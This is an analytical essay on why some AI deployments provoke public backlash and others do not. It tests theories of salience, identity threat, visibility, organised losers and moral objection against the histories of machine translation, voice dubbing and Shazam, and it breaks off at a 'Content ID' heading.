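# What predicts public backlash against particular AI deployments

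## What backlash means and which theories claim to predict it

Some uses of artificial intelligence provoke more public opposition than others. Machine translation spread for years and took paid work from human translators, but few people outside the profession protested. Image generators reached the general public in the summer of 2022, and by the following January artists had covered a leading portfolio site in protest images and sued the generators' makers. The contrast is odd because both technologies were trained on people's work and compete with the people who made it.

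Political scientists, economists and psychologists have proposed general explanations of when the public turns against something. Five of these explanations are relevant to AI. They are based on public attention, threatened identity, what people can see, how well those who lose out can organise, and moral judgement. Testing them requires a precise definition of what they should predict, and "backlash against AI" is too vague.

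*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) traces public resistance partly to the vagueness of the term "AI" in everyday talk and in law. It also argues that technology companies benefit from this confusion, because fear of a single all-purpose "AI" draws attention away from the harm that particular systems do. The claim about companies is hard to test. The point about vagueness is easier to accept, and asking about deployments addresses it. A deployment is the use of a technology by particular people for a particular purpose. A parent who generates a birthday card and a publisher who generates a book cover may use the same model, but people may react to the two deployments quite differently.

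Backlash means public opposition to a deployment that goes beyond private dislike, through protest, boycott, lawsuit, strike or demands for a ban. This definition includes the many opponents of AI who want consent or payment. Some political scientists reserve the word for movements that want to restore an earlier social order, which is too narrow here because these opponents don't want that.

### Opinion, mobilisation and binding limits

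Unfavourable poll answers, protests and new laws can each occur without the others. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates what people think about a thing from how they feel about it and how they act. The vast majority of questions in the 189 public opinion surveys it covers were only about what people think. Such questions do not distinguish someone who mildly regrets a use of AI from someone who would protest to stop it.

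A technology can provoke a backlash that leads to restrictions even when most people support it, as wind power did in Ontario. In 2009 the Canadian province passed a Green Energy Act that offered developers long-term contracts for wind turbines and took planning powers away from local communities. Stokes (2015), in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, cites a 2010 poll in which 90% of respondents supported wind energy in their region, yet more than 50 local groups campaigned against the governing Liberal Party. Private developers had chosen the sites, largely for their wind, so Stokes could compare voting precincts with and without turbines almost as if the sites had been chosen at random. The Liberal vote share fell by 4 to 10% where a turbine stood or was planned, a loss she estimates at about 6,050 votes across the province. In the 2011 election the party missed a majority by one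 seat, and the government then placed a de facto moratorium on new turbines. Ontario may be unusual, since American incumbents have not on average lost votes where turbines went up.

Ontario's anti-wind campaigners won even though they were a minority, and opponents of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, might do the same. A common argument attributes hostility to generative AI to a vocal minority. *Dream machine* (2026) makes this argument, citing the Stanford AI Index, in which 55% of people across 26 nations saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and a YouGov poll in which only 22% had grown more negative about generative AI over a year. Neither figure measures attitudes to particular uses, and a person can like a chatbot and still resent a machine-made novel.

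For comparing deployments, then, it makes sense to leave opinion off the scale and score only what people do and what they achieve:

- Level 0, none. Example: predictive text on a phone keyboard, which most users hardly think of as AI.
- Level 1, complaint within the affected group. Example: translators who object among themselves to low rates for correcting machine output.
- Level 2, wider public controversy. Example: Coca-Cola's AI-made Christmas advertisement of 2024, which critics mocked in the press and online and the company kept running.
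- Level 3, organised action. Example: the 2021 boycott campaign against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government that Google kept.
- Level 4, a binding limit or a withdrawal. Example: the algorithm that set British A-level grades in 2020, until student protests forced the authorities to drop it.

The examples for levels 3 and 4 appear in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 43 cases in which people made concrete demands of those who build or run AI systems. The cases also show where the scale is crude. European regulators' fines against the facial-recognition company Clearview AI score a 4, but they had less effect than that score suggests, because the company did not comply and had no establishment or assets in the European Union that regulators could reach. Many of the victories were partial or reversible,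 so a score means little without a date. A deployment also does not have to move through the levels in order, because a regulator can impose a limit before anyone has marched in protest.

### Salience

Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue compared with others. The classic account of how salience rises and falls is *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972), an essay on American concern for the environment. It describes a cycle that begins with a "pre-problem" stage, when a bad condition exists and some experts worry but the public does not. Objective conditions are usually worse at this stage than when the public starts to care. Then a dramatic event makes people alarmed but confident that society can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a fix would require, including benefits they would have to give up. They lose interest because they are discouraged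 or bored, and a newer issue replaces the old one. In the last stage, attention returns only occasionally and briefly, but the agencies and programmes founded during the period of excitement remain.

Not every problem goes through this cycle. Downs thought the likely candidates were problems that hurt a minority (usually under 15 per cent of the population), result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and have no exciting qualities or have lost them. Commissions lost to a free and popular tool fit this description quite well.

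Downs relied on his own impression of a single issue. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the pattern in 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Where the data allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. They counted agencies rather than measuring public anger, so this is indirect evidence about backlash, but it suggests that a brief outcry can produce rules and regulators that outlast it.

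Downs explains why attention comes and goes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains how attention affects who wins. He studied the rules on corporate control in Europe and Japan, a technical subject that few voters follow. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book on "quiet politics", Culpepper (2010) finds that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". While few people watch, managers use their expertise and contacts and largely get their way. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) argued that groups with fewer resources can win where they attract public concern, which they do through media coverage. By this reasoning, an AI company sets its own terms until a scandal or a strike puts the deployment in the news.

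It would count against this account if opponents won a binding limit while hardly anyone was paying attention, or if a deployment filled the news for a year and met no organised resistance. Some evidence already suggests that other parties can win quietly, since Culpepper accepts that Danish unions also do well when public attention is low. Tests of the account can also be circular. Protest makes news, so attention measured from the start of a protest will always seem to predict it. A fair test has to measure attention before the protest begins.

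### Identity threat

Identity threat is the sense that a machine's ability undermines what a person, a profession or humanity considers distinctive about itself. For example, an illustrator who loses commissions to a machine loses income, but she may also lose the sense that she can do what few others can.

The idea comes from the social identity theory of Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who proposed in 1979 that people draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to be distinct from others and compare well with them. In 1999 Nyla Branscombe and colleagues distinguished several kinds of threat to such an identity, including threats to a group's distinctiveness and to its value. AI can threaten a profession in both ways, since its members may fear that their skill no longer sets them apart or that outsiders now think less of it.

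Psychologists have extended the argument to the human species. In 2016 Francesco Ferrari, Maria Paola Paladino and Jolanda Jetten reported two studies in which they showed people pictures of robots that looked plainly mechanical, roughly human or exactly like a person. The robots that looked exactly like people raised the most concern about damage to humans, apparently because they blurred the line between human and machine. The studies recorded reactions to pictures and did not test whether discomfort leads to action, which is the weakest step in the theory as a predictor of backlash.

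If identity threat does drive backlash, opposition should be concentrated where machines take on skills that people prize as human, such as art or storytelling, and should be faint where they sort parcels. The theory would be weakened by silence about a machine that openly takes over a prized skill, or by fierce opposition to something that imitates no human skill, such as a data centre. It is also easy to fit after the event, because workers in almost any trade can describe it as a calling, as literary translators do. The test is fair only if researchers settle in advance how much the workers value the skill and how much everyone else does, since the two can differ. A skill that only its practitioners value highly should produce complaint at level 1 but nothing higher.

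### Visibility

People cannot oppose an AI deployment they do not notice, so backlash depends partly on visibility, meaning how easily ordinary people can tell that AI is in use and who loses by it. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) makes the political version of this argument, explaining how members of the US Congress vote when they fear for their seats. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate-student notes on the book, legislators consider both the voters who are paying attention and those who might start to. Voters are more likely to start when the burden is large relative to what they are used to, follows soon after the decision, and falls on people who live near one another, and when someone articulate is there to point it out. Leaders who want to pass a painful measure therefore try to break the "traceable link" between policy and effect, for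 example by burying the measure in a bill on many subjects.

Evidence from Ontario offers some support for Arnold's theory. The precincts that punished the provincial Liberals over wind turbines hardly punished the national Liberal Party, which had no power over the policy, so Stokes concluded that voters knew whom to blame. The theory does not fully fit AI, because most deployments never come before a legislature. A natural extension, which Arnold did not make himself, is that customers and employees can also punish a company only for harm they can trace to it.

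People can see that a deployment uses AI without seeing whom it harms. Readers of a web page labeled "machine translated" know how it was translated, but they don't see the translator who wasn't hired. An AI-made magazine cover, however, makes it easy to imagine the artist who would otherwise have drawn it. If visibility matters, opposition should jump when someone reveals a hidden use of AI, even though the harm hasn't changed. A deployment that met no protest even though its users and victims were in plain view would be evidence against this theory.

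Pi and colleagues list the attribution and tangibility of harm, together with public visibility, among the factors that shaped the outcomes of their 43 cases. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because they deliberately left out every case in which nobody made a concrete demand. Their work can help explain why one dispute reaches level 4 and another stalls at level 3, but not why most deployments never become disputes.

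### Organised losers

A rival explanation focuses on whether the people who are worse off can act together, rather than on what the public sees or feels. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that shared interests do not automatically produce shared action. Everyone in the group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they took part, so each member has a reason to leave the work to the rest. Small groups overcome this more easily because each member has more at stake and notices who is shirking. Large groups tend to need a private inducement, such as services for members only, or compulsion.

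James Q. Wilson developed a similar insight into a four-part classification in *The Politics of Regulation*, which he edited in 1980. He sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or are spread over many, and did the same for their benefits. When a few gain and the costs are spread over everyone, the beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists. When many gain a little and a few bear large costs, those few resist hard, and the policy needs a skilled advocate to get through. When both costs and benefits are concentrated, organised interests fight each other. When both are spread out, the outcome depends on ordinary majority politics.

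Wilson wrote about government policy, but AI deployments also benefit some people and harm others. A screenwriting tool threatens one occupation in one industry, while a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next, may do a little harm to nearly everybody. By Wilson's reasoning, the screenwriting tool should meet stronger resistance, and by Olson's, it matters a great deal that screenwriters have a union. Translators show why both concentrated losses and organization are necessary. Their losses are concentrated too, but many of them are freelancers scattered across countries, with no common employer to strike against.

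Opposition led by people who lose nothing and belong to no organisation would count against this theory, as would a strong union staying silent while its members lose work to software. Pi and colleagues complicate the theory by describing professional bodies, unions and groups of employees that contested AI to defend labour standards or ethics, even though there was no immediate harm. Organisation evidently strengthens grievances that have little to do with members' own losses.

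### Moral objection

Some people oppose a use because they think it is wrong, whoever gains or loses by it. The economist Alvin Roth gave this idea a precise form for markets in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), which begins with horse meat. In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 per cent to ban its sale for human consumption, although killing horses for other purposes remained legal. The law does nothing for food safety. Its supporters did not want to eat horses or let anyone else eat them, so as third parties they stopped sales between willing buyers and sellers.

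Roth's clearest example is dwarf tossing, a bar entertainment in which customers pay to throw a small person. French towns banned it in the name of human dignity. A performer who earned his living that way took his case to a United Nations committee, arguing that dignity consists in having a job, and lost despite evidence that he consented and benefited. Opposition of this kind shows consequence insensitivity, meaning that it continues even if the use proves safe and beneficial.

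Roth also noticed that some things people accept as gifts become repugnant once money is involved. Interest-free loans and unpaid adoption are familiar examples. Something similar may be happening when artists who gladly show their pictures online for free object to a company training a commercial model on them. Roth did not discuss AI, so this is an inference from his pattern.

Roth himself says that repugnance is hard to predict, which limits the theory's use for forecasting. In 1990 the United States created tradable rights to pollute with little controversy, but a year later a World Bank memo that suggested moving polluting industries to poor countries caused an uproar. Europeans accept crops bred by traditional crossing and heavily regulate those modified by recombinant DNA technology. Repugnance also fades, as it did towards life insurance and, in most places, lending at interest. Moral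 objection is a weaker explanation of a particular backlash if opponents stop protesting once they have secured their jobs or received some money, and a stronger one if they keep demanding a ban.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Research on risk perception bears on these explanations. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities, and the ratings reduced to two main dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal or unfairly distributed. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, unobservable or slow to show their harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. In one study, members of the American League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies,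 while experts, whose judgements followed estimates of annual deaths, ranked it twentieth.

An accident with an unfamiliar technology can therefore alarm people out of proportion to its death toll, because they take it as a sign of what might come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposes that risks experts consider minor can cause strong public concern because of how hazards interact with psychological, social and cultural processes.

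Dread plausibly explains fear of very powerful AI or self-driving cars. It explains much less of the contrast between translators and illustrators, since neither a bad translation program nor an image generator threatens most people with death. Dread is also a measure of perceived risk, and people can judge something risky without doing anything about it. It is therefore better treated as a source of salience than as a sixth predictor.

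### Where the predictions part

The theories often make the same prediction, but two hypothetical deployments help tell them apart. In one, an insurer quietly replaces its letter-writing staff with software, and the letters look the same as before. In the other, a museum openly hangs an AI-made portrait in a room for which it would never have commissioned a painter. The organised losers theory is almost alone in predicting serious backlash against the insurer, because a union would learn about the lost jobs from its members even without press coverage. It predicts no backlash against the museum, because no painter lost work, while identity threat and moral objection allow for an uproar.

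Salience and visibility are harder to separate because both predict little backlash against the insurer. Their predictions differ for something like predictive text, which nearly everyone sees but few people think is important. The levels below are interpretations of each theory on the 0 to 4 scale, which none of the original authors used.

| Explanation | Unnoticed use that costs jobs (the insurer) | Noticed use that costs no jobs (the museum) |
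|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0 or 1. The company sets the terms while few people watch. | 2 or more if the portrait becomes a leading issue, then a decline as attention moves on. |
| Identity threat | 1, from staff who see software match their skill. Outsiders have nothing to react to. | 2 or more if people regard portraiture as distinctively human, otherwise 0. |
| Visibility | 0 or 1, until someone exposes the link between the software and the lost jobs. | At most 2. People see the use but can point to no loser. |
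| Organised losers | 3 or 4 if a union represents the staff, 1 if they are on their own. | 0. Nobody has enough at stake to organise. |
| Moral objection | 0 while the use stays hidden. Disclosure matters only if people think the practice wrong in itself. | Anything from 2 to 4 if people think the portrait wrong in itself, for example because the model learned from artists who never agreed. |

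## Machine translation

Machine translation resembles the insurer in that comparison, because customers seldom saw the translators who lost work. Translators objected early, but publishers, literary circles and dubbing studios have had public disputes over AI only since 2023.

### From free web pages to language models

Carl Benedikt Frey, professor of AI and work at Oxford, dates the first significant attempt at automatic translation to 1954, on an IBM 701 computer. The 1966 American ALPAC report questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and research funding shrank. Babel Fish brought free translation to the web in 1997. Google launched Translate, which learned from vast amounts of existing bilingual text, in 2006 and released the phone app in 2010. It rebuilt the service around neural networks in 2016 and 2017. From late 2022, ChatGPT and other language models offered translation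 as one ability among many.

Professional translators produced much of the bilingual text that trained these systems. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) states that "Translators have been teaching AI for a long time." Translators could have made the same complaint about Google Translate in 2006 that illustrators now make about image generators, so a possible moral objection existed long before the public heard one.

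### How many jobs the free tool cost

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, compared 695 local labour markets because Google Translate reached the whole United States at once, leaving no group of Americans without access for comparison. They used regional interest in the tool to estimate how heavily each market used it, then checked whether employment of translators and interpreters grew more slowly after 2010 where use was higher.

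According to lecture notes on the study published by Coconote, each 1% increase in machine translation use was associated with a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in the growth of translator employment. Frey writes that this adds up to about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than expected without widespread use of the technology. Job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese also became scarcer in areas that used machine translation heavily, though less so in IT and engineering.

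A simple comparison of this kind could mislead, because a city whose translation trade was already declining might have turned to the free tool for that reason. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore added an instrumental variable, according to the abstract of the full paper. Such a variable affects how much a place uses the tool but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where the tool should have had no effect. Both checks supported the result.

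The translation company wxrks objects in *is google translate replacing translators* that people who search for Google Translate mostly want to read a web page, while large companies buy translation through long-term contracts. This is a fair criticism of using searches to measure use of the tool. The company's other complaint, that agencies rarely advertise jobs, affects the findings on language skills more than the main result, which rests on employment data. Translators can also work for clients elsewhere. A translator in Ohio may lose a client in California, so use of the tool in Ohio is a poor measure of the competition she faces. Comparing places also shows only that some did worse than others, and estimating a national total requires an assumption about what would have happened without the tool. If cheap foreign freelancers won more work in the same cities over the same years, only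 a valid instrumental variable could separate their effect from Google's.

Other data are mixed. The OECD's *Not lost in translation* tracked online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019, and Lightcast (2023), which supplied the data, summarised the result as no cut in job postings. That is consistent with a shortfall against expected growth, because postings can hold steady in a trade that would otherwise have grown. Evidence from freelance platforms is clearer. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* uses Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment and finds that human translators completed fewer transactions on a large online labour market afterwards. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compares translation freelancers with similar freelancers in construction design before and after the release of ChatGPT, and estimates that the translators took on 9.0% fewer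 jobs.

### Resistance inside the trade

As translation software improved, agencies turned to post-editing, in which they run a text through a translation system and pay a translator to correct the output, usually at a lower rate than for a fresh translation. In *Why do many translators resist post-editing?*, Sakamoto (2019) investigated translators' reluctance to do this work, using a 2016 focus group of 16 project managers from British translation companies, the websites of 155 companies and two training manuals for post-editors.

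The project managers, who hand out the work, said freelancers disliked post-editing because it was boring and paid less. Clients wanted lower prices, so the managers felt they had to pay translators less, and they worried that the best ones would leave. One manual advised spending "up to 2 seconds" looking at a segment of machine output, and post-editors had instructions about which mistakes to leave uncorrected.

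Sakamoto explains translators' resistance with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that skill and prestige are forms of capital, as money is. Translators earn their standing through knowledge that takes years to build. Post-editing rewards speed and savings, so translators who move into it find that their skills count for less and resent the change. This is identity threat in a profession, but the evidence for it is second-hand. Sakamoto heard from managers rather than translators, and only one of the 16 said that their company offered post-editing. She also discusses a proposal to pay post-editors more per hour than ordinary translators, which she expects would weaken their resistance. If she is right, translators objected largely because of pay and standing, and few thought machine translation wrong in itself.

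Salaried translators had doubts too. For *Human factors in machine translation and post-editing among institutional translators* (2016), Cadwell, Castilho and colleagues held focus groups with 70 European Commission translators to learn why some used machine translation and others avoided it. In a 2018 follow-up, Cadwell and two co-authors compared institutional translators with a company's in-house translators. Later researchers cite that comparison as evidence that reluctance depends on pay, experience and the type of work, and that some texts do not suit the software. Rossi and Chevrot, who also studied Commission translators, found that acceptance depended partly on the translators' sense of control, how using the tool affected their image, and their fear of the tool.

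Ten years after Sakamoto's focus group, translators' complaints were much the same, but the pay cuts were larger. In the Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television in Czech, said a big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator said agencies in her field had halved their rates per word. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, called careful checking "two or three times harder" than translating.

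Translators took such grievances to the industry. *The use of machine translation in human translation workflows*, which the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting hosts on its website, recommends that agencies stop basing pay solely on how many changes a post-editor makes and stop secretly tracking keystrokes and working time. It also calls for clients and wider society to learn what machine translation can and cannot do. These complaints all stayed at level 1.

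### Why the public stayed out of it

The most obvious explanation for why translators did not start a public campaign is that they lack a common employer. A freelancer who turns down a post-editing rate usually just loses the job. The Financial Times newsletter reports that many experienced translators refused post-editing, and that less skilled and experienced people replaced them as they left the market. The agencies lost some quality but never faced a strike. Lacking a common employer cannot explain everything, though, since the Commission's translators share one and did not start a public campaign either. As salaried staff, they probably had less to lose. Both the lack of organisation and the size of the loss seem to matter.

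Most translation is also anonymous. Of the 37 companies whose websites offered post-editing, ten did not mention who did it, and Sakamoto refers to "a culture of silence" among practitioners about using machine translation. Customers may not notice a drop in quality either. Slator's *Google Machine Translation Evaluation* describes a 2021 study in which Google researchers found that professional translators clearly preferred human work and ranked translation systems very differently from inexperienced raters. Anonymity as an explanation fits the later record fairly well, because protest grew louder where people could name the person who stood to lose, such as a literary translator credited in a book or an actor with a famous voice.

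A third explanation is that many users would never have hired a translator, so they felt they were gaining something at nobody's expense. *Breaking the Language Barriers* finds that American financial analysts made more accurate forecasts about firms with business abroad after Google Translate arrived, especially analysts with limited language skills. Paying customers also gained. Slow Boring, in *how human translators are coping*, reports that services combining software with a human editor cost about 40% less than conventional translation, and that clients responded by having more documents translated. Frey notes that the American translation industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. All this gave the public a reason to like the technology, but it doesn't explain the lack of backlash by itself, because most people who use image generators would never have hired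 an illustrator either, and illustrators still provoked a public fight.

Gradual improvement is a weaker explanation for public calm about machine translation than it looks, because the sudden gain in quality from neural translation evidently did not turn the press against the technology. *Machine Translation in the News* (Nunes Vieira, 2020) examined 284 English-language newspaper articles from 30 countries, published between 1986 and June 2019, that had machine translation in the headline. Nunes Vieira classed 57% as mainly positive, 29% as mainly negative and the rest as neutral, and the launch of neural translation made no difference to the balance. The articles mostly concern the public's use of raw machine output rather than translators' pay. He coded nearly all of them himself, and a second coder who checked a tenth of them agreed on 80% of the answers. The small number of headlines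 over 33 years suggests that salience was low throughout.

Google Translate mostly prevented new translation jobs from appearing, so no employer announced 28,000 dismissals, and graduates who chose another career had no one to blame. John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor's FT newsletter supports this reading.

In its American data, the number of translators and interpreters rose steeply until about 2010 and then barely grew. It has fallen markedly only in the last five years, leaving translators' share of all jobs almost 20% below its peak. Public disputes began in the same period, which fits this explanation. But Čermoch and his colleagues lost income from work they already had, and they responded with private refusals rather than a campaign. Losing income is evidently not enough to cause a public backlash if nobody else can see the loss.

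### Literary translation

Unlike most translators, literary translators are credited by name, and readers sometimes follow them. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers and translators, surveyed its members and other authors. More than a third of the translators who answered said they had lost work to generative AI, and over 40% said their income had fallen in value. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures may overstate the losses.

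Translators' associations then turned to training data. In a 2025 position paper, the International Federation of Translators raised copyright questions about companies harvesting public text and called for openness about how they use it. The American Literary Translators Association (ALTA) co-filed a brief in a copyright case involving OpenAI, which scores a 3. Individual translators have also told their stories through projects such as Translators Against the Machine. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that contributors have varied opinions of the technology itself but agree more on how companies use it to devalue their work.

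In 2026 the associations and their members were still arguing about which parts of the work human translators should claim as their own. At a summit in Seoul in August, speakers advised translators to stop competing on speed and to stress that a person takes responsibility for a translation's cultural and ethical choices (Lee 2026, *AI can translate words, but doesn't bear responsibility, experts say*). One speaker, Stine An, described AI as a useful assistant for routine work. At the Frankfurt book fair in October, researchers presented work on how publishing staff use AI and why literary translators still fear for their livelihoods (Facchini 2026, *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*), but neither event amounted to a call for a ban.

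Two incidents drew wider attention. In September a Chinese literature student's AI tool translated Haruki Murakami's new novel into Mandarin in four hours for about $2, and Sixth Tone's *Did AI Find Murakami's Voice?* (2026) describes a literary world divided over it. In December the Korean publisher Geulhangari stopped selling a book and offered refunds after it emerged that AI had translated it and that the credited translator did not exist, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Book Translation Controversy* (2026). The withdrawal scores a 4, but it involved only one title. It is hard to tell whether readers objected to the AI translation or to the false credit. Either way, the protest followed disclosure, as the visibility theory predicts.

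### Dubbing and subtitling

Subtitlers and dubbing actors often work on the same programmes for the same streaming services, but only the actors have won public concessions. Viewers may know a dubbing actor's voice for decades without knowing any subtitler's name. Dubbing actors also have unions or associations in several countries.

Backlash against AI dubbing has gone furthest in Spain and France. In 2025 Pasave, a platform uniting most Spanish dubbing and voice-over unions, pushed studios to include anti-AI clauses in contracts, according to *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA* (Del Amo, 2026), written for a Madrid dubbing school. In January 2026 eight French actors wrote to two American companies, Fish Audio and VoiceDub, that offered cloned versions of their voices. They demanded removal of the voices and €20,000 each. Seventeen more actors joined them. VoiceDub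 agreed to remove the voices in February, and Fish Audio withdrew 47 voice models in the spring. About 4,000 actors and filmmakers signed a letter against the "systematic looting" of performances, and a campaign with the slogan #TouchezpasmonVF ("hands off my French version") defended dubbing by humans.

The actors had stronger legal arguments than translators usually do. Their lawyers argue that French law protects a voice as part of the person, that European data protection law treats it as biometric data, and that the platforms unfairly exploited the actors' reputations. The victory is partial, because the companies had not paid the damages by November 2026. In Spain, where Pasave is also considering legal action, platforms tend to delete clones on request, but the clones soon reappear.

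German actors have been fighting Netflix over a contract clause that would let the company train AI on their voices. Natascha Geisler, the German voice of Jennifer Lopez since 2000, refused to sign and lost several jobs. In tv-media.at's *Ärger mit Netflix* (2026), she says that the actors are not against technology and that the dispute is about copyright and the right to one's own voice. She would work for Netflix again without the clause. Colleagues have taken over her roles, so her refusal alone achieved little, as Olson would have expected.

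Amazon Prime Video removed an AI dub of the film *Deadly Patient* after viewers heard garbled lines, including one in broken German that roughly means "I should have died there." Amazon withdrew the dub because it was bad, so the case provides little evidence of how viewers would react to a good one. The French and Spanish disputes are better evidence about consent, but they concerned voices, and nobody in them was defending the person who translates the script.

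### Readers who cannot tell

*Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026), a December news item in the book-trade newsletter The Publisher, reported that experienced readers could not identify AI translations but still preferred human ones. It covered the AI engineer Vitalii Vlasiuk's reanalysis of an experiment that Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) published in June as *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine', but readers still prefer human translations*.

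Ferstler and colleagues recruited 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year and gave each the openings of two novels, about 8,000 words long, in two English versions. The 15 novels came from French, Polish and Japanese. A professional had translated one version for publication, and AI agents had drafted, reviewed and revised the other. The researchers chose translations published in 2025 and 2026 to reduce the chance that the models' training data included them. Participants read each version in full without knowing which was which, and a day or more later compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words.

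After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could easily be due to chance. When they compared passages side by side, they preferred it in 522 of 772 (67.6%), a statistically significant majority. They praised the human translations for smoothness and for keeping them inside the story. They correctly guessed which translation was AI in 34 of 60 cases after reading one version and in 17 of 30 after reading both, no better than chance. In making these guesses, some looked for dashes or assumed that AI avoids swearing.

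Readers believed that the version they preferred was the human one in 28 of the 30 comparisons, including all 11 in which they preferred the AI translation. They may have assumed that good prose must be human, but the experiment used no labels, so it cannot show whether learning which translation was AI would have changed their minds. Researchers have tested labels more directly with pictures.

The sample is small, models are especially strong in English, and quality varied a lot from book to book. Readers chose the AI version in 4% of passages for one novel and 88% for another. The two readers of each book agreed on the better excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books. Automatic quality measures scored the AI translations higher. Vlasiuk found that AI systems preserved 89 to 98% of the units of meaning, while published translators reworked the text much more, and concluded that AI judges overlook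 a distinctive literary voice. A publisher that relied on such measures might therefore switch to AI without realising that readers would slightly prefer a human translation. Readers probably wouldn't realise it either, so a backlash is unlikely unless someone tells them.

### Backlash levels and the five predictors

The levels below are highest where the public could recognise the person who lost out and where that person belonged to an organised group. Dubbing scores high on all the predictors except salience, so we cannot tell from this case alone which of them mattered most.

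| Phase | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free web and phone translation, 2006–2015 | 1 | Low | Moderate, within the trade | Low: people see the tool but not the loser | Low | Low |
| Neural translation and post-editing, 2016–2022 | 1 | Low | High within the trade, low outside it | Low | Low | Low |
| Post-editing and subtitling with language models, 2022–2026 | 1 | Low to moderate | High within the trade | Low | Low | Low to moderate |
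| Literary translation, 2023–2026 | 2 to 3, and 4 for one Korean title | Moderate | High | Low until disclosure, then high | Moderate, through associations | Moderate, over training data and deception |
| AI dubbing and voice cloning, 2025–2026 | 4 in France and Spain, 3 in Germany | Moderate | High | High | High | High, over consent |

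## Music recognition and automatic copyright filters

Google Translate took work from translators, though few outsiders noticed. Shazam, the app that names a song playing nearby, harmed hardly anyone and has met almost no opposition. Video platforms use the same kind of matching in their copyright filters, and a European law that made such filters nearly compulsory set off mass protests in 2019.

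### How a phone names a song

Shazam launched in Britain in 2002. Users dialled a short number, held the phone towards the music and received a text message with the title and artist. Wang, one of the company's founders, explained the method in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003).

The software starts with a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. It keeps only the peaks, the points with more energy than everything around them, because these are the most likely to survive background noise and a poor phone line. It then discards their loudness. Wang calls the resulting scatter of dots a constellation map because it looks like a star field.

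A single peak does little to identify a song, because many songs have one at the same frequency. The software pairs each peak with several others nearby and turns each pair into a short code made of the two frequencies and the time between them. If each number takes 10 bits, the code has 30 bits and is about a million times more specific than one peak. The code doesn't include the pair's position in the song, so a clip from the middle produces the same codes as that part of the full recording.

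Noise that wipes out either peak in a pair destroys the code. If each peak survives with probability p, a given pair survives with probability p². Pairing each peak with F others mostly solves this problem, since the chance that a peak survives along with at least one partner is p × [1 − (1 − p)^F]. With p at 0.3 and F at 10, a given pair survives 9% of the time, but a peak keeps at least one working code 29% of the time, close to the 30% chance that the peak itself survives. Wang estimated that the method takes ten times the storage but makes searches about 10,000 times faster.

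The database lists every code from every song, with the song's identity and the time the code occurs. A clip's codes will match a few entries in many songs by chance, but in the right song the matches share the same time difference between song and clip. If codes 2 and 5 seconds into the clip match codes 62 and 65 seconds into a song, the difference is 60 seconds in both cases. The software counts the matches that share the same difference and reports the song if the count passes a threshold, which the company sets according to how many false matches it will accept.

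Wang tested Shazam on 250 clips mixed with noise from a busy pub, using a database of 10,000 tracks. It recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise had about eight times the power of the music. It can tell apart two performances of a song that sound identical to people, though Wang did not expect it to recognise live versions. He designed the system's steps by hand rather than training a model on examples, so a strict definition of AI might exclude Shazam.

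### A service without losers

People use Shazam by choice, and it does a task that nobody did for a living. Musicians gained from the service because its website let users buy the CD, and by 2009 about 8% of users were buying a track after identifying it. Shazam's audio fingerprints keep too little of a recording to replace it, so musicians had no reason to complain, as they now do about AI-generated music, that companies had trained a competitor on their work without consent. A firm called Tune Hunter did sue Shazam in 2009, but over a patent, and the two settled within a year.

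Shazam probably doesn't count as an automation wave. Automation usually replaces work that people were doing, whereas Shazam answered questions that had mostly gone unanswered. The lack of backlash against it therefore doesn't show that the public tolerates job losses. It is also weak evidence about identity threat. Some DJs and collectors take pride in recognising obscure records, but few people think this skill is part of what makes humans special, so the theory also predicts little backlash. Shazam does show that a machine can publicly outperform the human ear without upsetting millions of users, and it provides a baseline for judging more contentious uses of the same technology.

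### Content ID

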